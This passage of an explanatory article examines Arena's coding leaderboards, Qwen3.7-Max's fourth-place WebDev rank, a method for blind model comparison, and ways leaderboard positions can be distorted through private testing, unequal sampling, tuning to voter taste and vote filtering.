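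Arena's launch table has 18 entries. GPT-5.5 at the "high" setting was first, at 10.7% above the average, and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 was second, at 9.5% above. GLM-5.1 was eighth, at 3.4% above, ahead of every Google model. Qwen3.7-Max was not listed. The only Alibaba model was the older Qwen3.6 Plus, which was 3.4% below average.

Arena also measured how often models finished requests with several parts. The models covered every part in 58% of cases, left a part incomplete in 34% and silently dropped one in 8%. A WebDev voter who doesn't compare the result with the original request could easily overlook a missing part.

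Scores from June are not comparable with those from the autumn. In September Arena changed how it measures corrections, because the old method gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time. It changed the signal for failed commands in October and introduced a new overall index in November.

#### The Fullstack leaderboard

Arena added full-stack development to Code Arena on 2 July and opened a leaderboard for it on 28 July. Models could now build applications with a database, user accounts and connections to outside services. Arena's examples include a members-only shop and a learning app that saves each user's progress.

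This makes some hidden faults visible. A user can log out of the shop, come back and see whether the basket is still there. Other faults remain hard to spot. Models can now set up rules that limit which database records each customer may read, but to test those rules, a user needs a second account and has to try opening another customer's orders.

The summary page *Code Arena Launches Full-Stack Benchmarking for AI Coding Models* ranks Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 first at launch but does not give a rank for Qwen3.7-Max.

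Arena's changelog has no entry up to late October adding Qwen3.7-Max to Agent Arena or the Fullstack leaderboard. It doesn't list the models the Fullstack leaderboard opened with, so Qwen3.7-Max could have been one of them. Arena added Qwen3.8-Max, the successor to Qwen3.7-Max, to Agent Arena on 17 August.

#### Text and text-based coding

Arena listed only the preview of Qwen3.7-Max on its text leaderboard, and the changelog has no later text entry for the released version. The preview was reportedly the top Chinese model there in May, and it was 17th in the coding category in August, according to IT之家.

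Many new models had appeared since May, and by early September Qwen3.7-Max had dropped to 38th on the WebDev leaderboard. Its 17th place therefore does not mean that it was much worse at answering coding questions than at building web pages.

The table below compares the available rankings. Each ranking covers a different set of models, so the order within a column is more informative than the exact numbers.

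| Model | WebDev votes, late May | Agent Arena, June | Tencent's test, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4 | not listed | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 | 11 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 (xHigh, in Codex) | 1 (high) and 5 | 8 (xHigh, in Codex) |

GPT-5.5's rank changes the most across the three rankings. It is below the other models on the WebDev leaderboard and above them in the other two columns. The headlines about Qwen3.7-Max beating OpenAI were about the WebDev leaderboard, the only one of the three rankings in which OpenAI did badly.

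### Choosing a model

A WebDev rank is most useful for shortlisting models for landing pages, prototypes, small browser tools and other front-end work that people will judge mainly by using it. Buyers do best to start with the category closest to their project and to treat models within the margin of error as equal. In May 2026, a buyer with this kind of work had good reason to try Qwen3.7-Max alongside Claude.

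The Fullstack leaderboard is a better starting point for choosing a model to build an application with accounts or payments, but someone still has to review the security of the finished code. Agent Arena is more relevant to long tasks that a model carries out with tools. No leaderboard can show how well a model will work in a company's existing codebase, so the company has to try it there.

A small blind comparison takes a day or two:

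1. Collect about 20 tasks from recent work, in the proportions in which they normally come up. Include changes to existing code if that is part of the job.
2. Write a short checklist for each task before seeing any results. It should cover what the program must do, what should happen when a user makes a mistake, and any rules for the code.
3. Give both models the same request, the same files and the same number of attempts. Use the harness and reasoning setting planned for everyday work.
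4. Ask a colleague to label the results A and B at random and to remove anything that identifies the model. Show them only when both are ready. Potato's *Model Arena* is one tool that can send a request to several models and keep count of the wins, but check that it hides their names.
5. Go through the checklist first, then record which result you prefer. Spend at least five minutes on each application. Enter invalid data, reload the page and try it on a narrow screen. For existing code, run the project's own tests and have a developer read the changes.
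6. Count the checklist results and the preferences separately. A model that wins on looks but fails more checks may still be right for a prototype, but not for a shop that takes payments.

With 20 tasks and no ties, one model needs at least 15 wins to make luck an unlikely explanation. If five tasks end in a tie, it needs at least 12 wins in the remaining 15. A test of this size detects only large differences. A model that users prefer 75% of the time has about a 62% chance of reaching 15 wins. At 57%, the predicted win rate for Qwen3.7-Max against Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, the chance is only about 8%. If neither model reaches the threshold, price, speed and data protection are better grounds for choosing than a few places on a leaderboard.

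## Checking whether a leaderboard place has been distorted

There is no public evidence that anyone manipulated Qwen3.7-Max's fourth place, but a ranking can mislead even when everyone follows the rules. Outsiders can't rule out every distortion because Arena lets companies test unreleased models in private and does not publish how many versions they tried or how each one scored.

### Testing several versions and publishing the best

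Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model and collects 1,500 votes on each in private. Each score has a margin of error of about 17 points, so some versions will score too high by luck and others too low. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 13 points above their true strength. If the company releases that version and keeps its private votes, the model's public score will start about 13 points too high on average. With two versions the average gain is about 5 points, and with 27 it is about 17.

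This gain shrinks as people vote on the released model, and would be down to about 7 points after another 1,500 votes. But real versions also differ from each other, and a company can use private tests to find the one voters like best. The advantage from choosing that version lasts, even if another version writes safer or tidier code.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force when Qwen3.7-Max joined the leaderboard, allows a company to submit several unreleased versions for testing under anonymous labels. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each version and shares the results privately with the company, which can withdraw a version at any time.

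Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) make the main critique of this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They studied the chat leaderboard and finished before Code Arena existed. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience of submitting those models prompted the study.

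In a sample of battles from January to March 2025, the researchers found 27 private versions from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs. These counts exclude Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and vision. Adding the vision leaderboard brings Meta's total to 43.

It is less clear how much private testing raises a score. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but the detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena called that assumption arbitrary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Luck alone would give the best of 50 equally good versions about 14 points, so Arena's estimate seems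 to cover luck but not real differences between versions. Arena considers it good that tests help companies find their best model.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap slightly larger than chance would likely produce.

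The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. The researchers called it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test under them. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

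Arena first responded publicly that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) objected that this did not address cherry-picking. He asked for a note beside each top model giving the number of versions the company had tested and all their scores.

### What Arena has changed

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has put a "preliminary" tag on the score of any model that it tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena had planned to tag scores only when a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the tag after 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

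The tag means that a score may still be partly due to luck, but it does not show whether the company tested one version or thirty.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy a year later.

| Recommendation in April 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and allow no withdrawals | Arena gives private scores only to the company, which can withdraw unreleased models |
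| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies can test several versions, with no limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models | No such rule |
| Give more battles to pairs of models with uncertain results | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can get more battles |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

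The 2026 policy also states that Arena cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun, so a company can't pull a released model from the test because it is doing badly. The policy that LMArena (2025) published the previous September did not state this restriction.

### Unequal numbers of battles

Arena decides how often each model appears in battles. Singh and colleagues report that on the chat leaderboard in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

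Extra battles make a model's score more precise and can give the company more user requests to learn from. They don't raise the score by themselves, because they bring losses as well as wins. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%.

Arena disputed the paper's figures for open models, saying they had received 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the smaller figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper gives those models 8.9% and open-weight models another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

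A model that stops appearing can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When users' requests shifted from one kind to the other and one model dropped out halfway, the final order of all four changed. The model that left kept a score from the old tasks, which distorted the scores of its former opponents. This could also happen on Code Arena, where requests have moved from single pages towards larger applications.

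Readers can check for unequal sampling by comparing vote counts. Code Arena's total grew by about 38,300 votes between Arena's snapshots of 5 and 19 June. If all 90 models had appeared equally often, each would have received about 425 votes a week. Qwen3.7-Max received about 1,522 in what was probably its first week, more than three times as many.

This fits the policy of showing new models more often. The advantage did not last, and by early September Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.1 had each averaged about 500 votes a week since joining the leaderboard.

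### Tuning a model to voters' taste

The best-known case of tuning involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, the version that did well on the chat leaderboard turned out to differ from the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the leaderboard version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the released version to the platform.

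Surge AI reports that the tuned version answered the question "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis. The company also checked 500 votes from the chat leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI competes with Arena for customers, and the 52% figure is based on its own opinion of the answers.

Training on Arena data can also improve a model's results on Arena prompts. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, using training data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy against a Llama model on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On a general knowledge test, the two copies trained with Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

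The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge do not represent its live leaderboard. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a company would climb with real voters.

Users also repeat prompts, which makes past prompts useful for training. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, so a company that tests more versions gets more of this data.

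Arena can correct for some aspects of style. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes how the group adjusted scores for the length and formatting of answers, which changed the ranking. Such a correction doesn't transfer easily from one leaderboard to another. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying it by default to its search leaderboard because style affected those votes differently. For web pages, the equivalent would be features such as colour, animation and layout, which are harder to measure and are partly what the user asked for.

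A company could influence the result without retraining its model, because the policy of April 2026 let companies choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. For example, an instruction to add animations might win votes that the output ordinary customers get would not. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, no longer mentions this option. Neither Arena nor Alibaba mentioned a special system prompt when they announced Qwen3.7-Max's rank.

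A model tuned to win votes would do much better in votes than in tests of whether its software works. Qwen3.7-Max does not fit that pattern. In Tencent's test, its pages scored lower for looks than Claude Opus 4.7's and about the same as GLM-5.1's, and it met nearly as many functional requirements as either model.

### Careless and coordinated votes

Careless votes mostly narrow the gaps between models' scores. If one voter in ten chooses at random, a model that should win 60% of its battles against another wins 59%, and its lead shrinks from about 70 points to 63. The order stays the same unless the models are already very close.

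A group that coordinates its votes can change the order of the leaderboard. About 75 extra votes for Qwen3.7-Max would have raised its score by 16 points in May, equal to its lead over GLM-5.1. But people can't choose which models they get in a battle. If Qwen3.7-Max appeared in about 8% of battles, as the vote counts suggest, the group would have needed around 900 battles to meet it 75 times. They would have had to wait for two models to build an application in each battle, and to recognise which one was Qwen3.7-Max when it appeared. Nobody has reported such a campaign for Qwen3.7-Max.

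Arena has several filters against bad votes, which it describes in its changelog:

- Since 17 September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal, for instance because they choose arbitrarily.
- Since October 2025 it has removed the rare battles in which a model met itself.
- On 13 January 2026 it began applying its filters for data quality and leaked identities more consistently to all votes. It also started removing duplicate votes on the text-to-image and video leaderboards.

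The January changes had little effect on the rankings, although Arena warned that leaderboards with fewer votes could shift more. The entry does not mention duplicate votes on Code Arena, so it is unclear whether Arena was already removing them there.

LMSYS (2024) wrote that its method of identifying abnormal users was public. Arena's 2025 changelog entry does not give the newer filter's thresholds. Outsiders can look for odd results in the battle data that Arena releases, but only Arena can see the full voting record behind a score.

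### Voters who recognise a model

Hiding the models' names works only if the applications don't reveal which models built them. A model might put its maker's name in the page footer or in a code comment. During a battle, a user could also ask the models who made them. Arena has an identity filter for such leaks.

A regular user might also recognise a model by the colours it tends to use, its layouts or how quickly it works, and no filter for names could catch that. Recognition matters only if it affects the vote, for example because the user wants a particular company to win. A newly released model may attract both fans and sceptics, and an outsider can't tell from the score which group had more influence.

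Arena could test whether recognizing a model affects how people vote by asking some voters to guess the models before they vote. If those who guessed correctly voted differently from everyone else, recognition would be affecting the ranking.

### Votes from direct chats

Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats on 12 May 2026. These votes make scores more precise. They also come with longer and harder requests, including more coding.

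Arena found that they are biased towards the model on the left and towards models from the same maker as the one that wrote the earlier answers. The second bias may arise because such a model's answer fits the earlier ones better.

To correct for both effects, Arena adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation. In simplified form, the chance that the left-hand model A beats model B becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b + p + m)/400))

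Here a and b are the models' scores, and p is the advantage of being on the left. The term m is positive if only A has the same maker as the model that wrote the earlier messages, negative if only B does, and otherwise zero. Both p and m are zero in ordinary battles. If m were 40 points and p were zero, A would win 56% of battles against an equally strong B. The calculation attributes the extra wins to the shared maker, so they don't raise A's score. Arena's announcement does not give the real size of either effect.

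Arena did not name Code Arena among the leaderboards it corrected, so Code Arena either had no such votes or counted them uncorrected. The Qwen3.7-Max build on Code Arena dates from 17 May, so all its votes came after the change.

If Code Arena did count uncorrected votes, the preference for the left side would do little harm, since each model should appear on the left about half the time. The advantage for models with the same maker would not cancel out, and would help companies whose models people often choose for direct chats. There is no particular reason to think Alibaba gained more from it than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

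### Arena's paying customers

Arena sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. LMArena's *New Product* (2025) introduced the service in September 2025, offering AI labs, other businesses and developers detailed analyses of how a model performs with Arena's users. The service's annualized revenue was $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so this income is not guaranteed to continue.

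Arena therefore has a reason to keep AI companies happy, but it needs the public to trust its rankings, since its evaluations would be worth less otherwise. It also depends on its users for votes. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, tells them that by voting they help to sustain "a free and independent platform".

Arena's ownership also raises a question about its independence. TechCrunch (2026) introduced an interview with the founders by asking how they could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank also back them, and it listed "structural neutrality" among the topics. The investors that The Next Web names are venture capital firms, not AI labs.

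Under Arena's policy, a model's place on the leaderboard depends on public access to the model and on votes, not on payment. Singh and colleagues accused Arena of favouring some companies in testing and sampling, but not of selling ranks. Their study came out before the paid service existed.

A company that buys evaluations from Arena could benefit even if Arena doesn't change any votes, because detailed reports on what users like would help it choose or train a version of its model that does well on the public leaderboard. Arena and Qwen did not say in their announcements of the fourth place whether Alibaba buys these evaluations.

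### What is known about Qwen3.7-Max's testing

Alibaba publicly tested part of its new generation of models as a preview on Arena's text and vision leaderboards. Arena's policy lets it list a model before release if the company publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena has not said whether it used this rule for the preview.

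The version on Code Arena apparently dates from three days before the release, and Arena may have collected some of the 1,522 votes during those days. If votes came in at an even pace, these early votes would make up well under half of the total. If Arena did count them, its policy required a preliminary tag until enough votes had come in after the release.

It is unclear whether the score had that tag. Arena's changelog entry, the two companies' posts and the June snapshots don't mention one. But changelog entries normally give only a model's name and leaderboard, and the snapshots are short summaries, so a tag on the full table could be missing from all of them.

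How the score changed later gives some indication of how lucky it was. Qwen3.7-Max's score fell between late May and early September, but its lead over GLM-5.1 shrank by only about 7 points, well within the margin of error. Most of the drop was therefore not specific to Alibaba's model.

This makes a large lucky gain from private testing unlikely, but Alibaba may still have tested several candidates and chosen the one voters liked best. That advantage would not fade with new votes. The rules allow Alibaba's competitors to do the same, and the effect on the ranking would depend on how many versions each company had tried.
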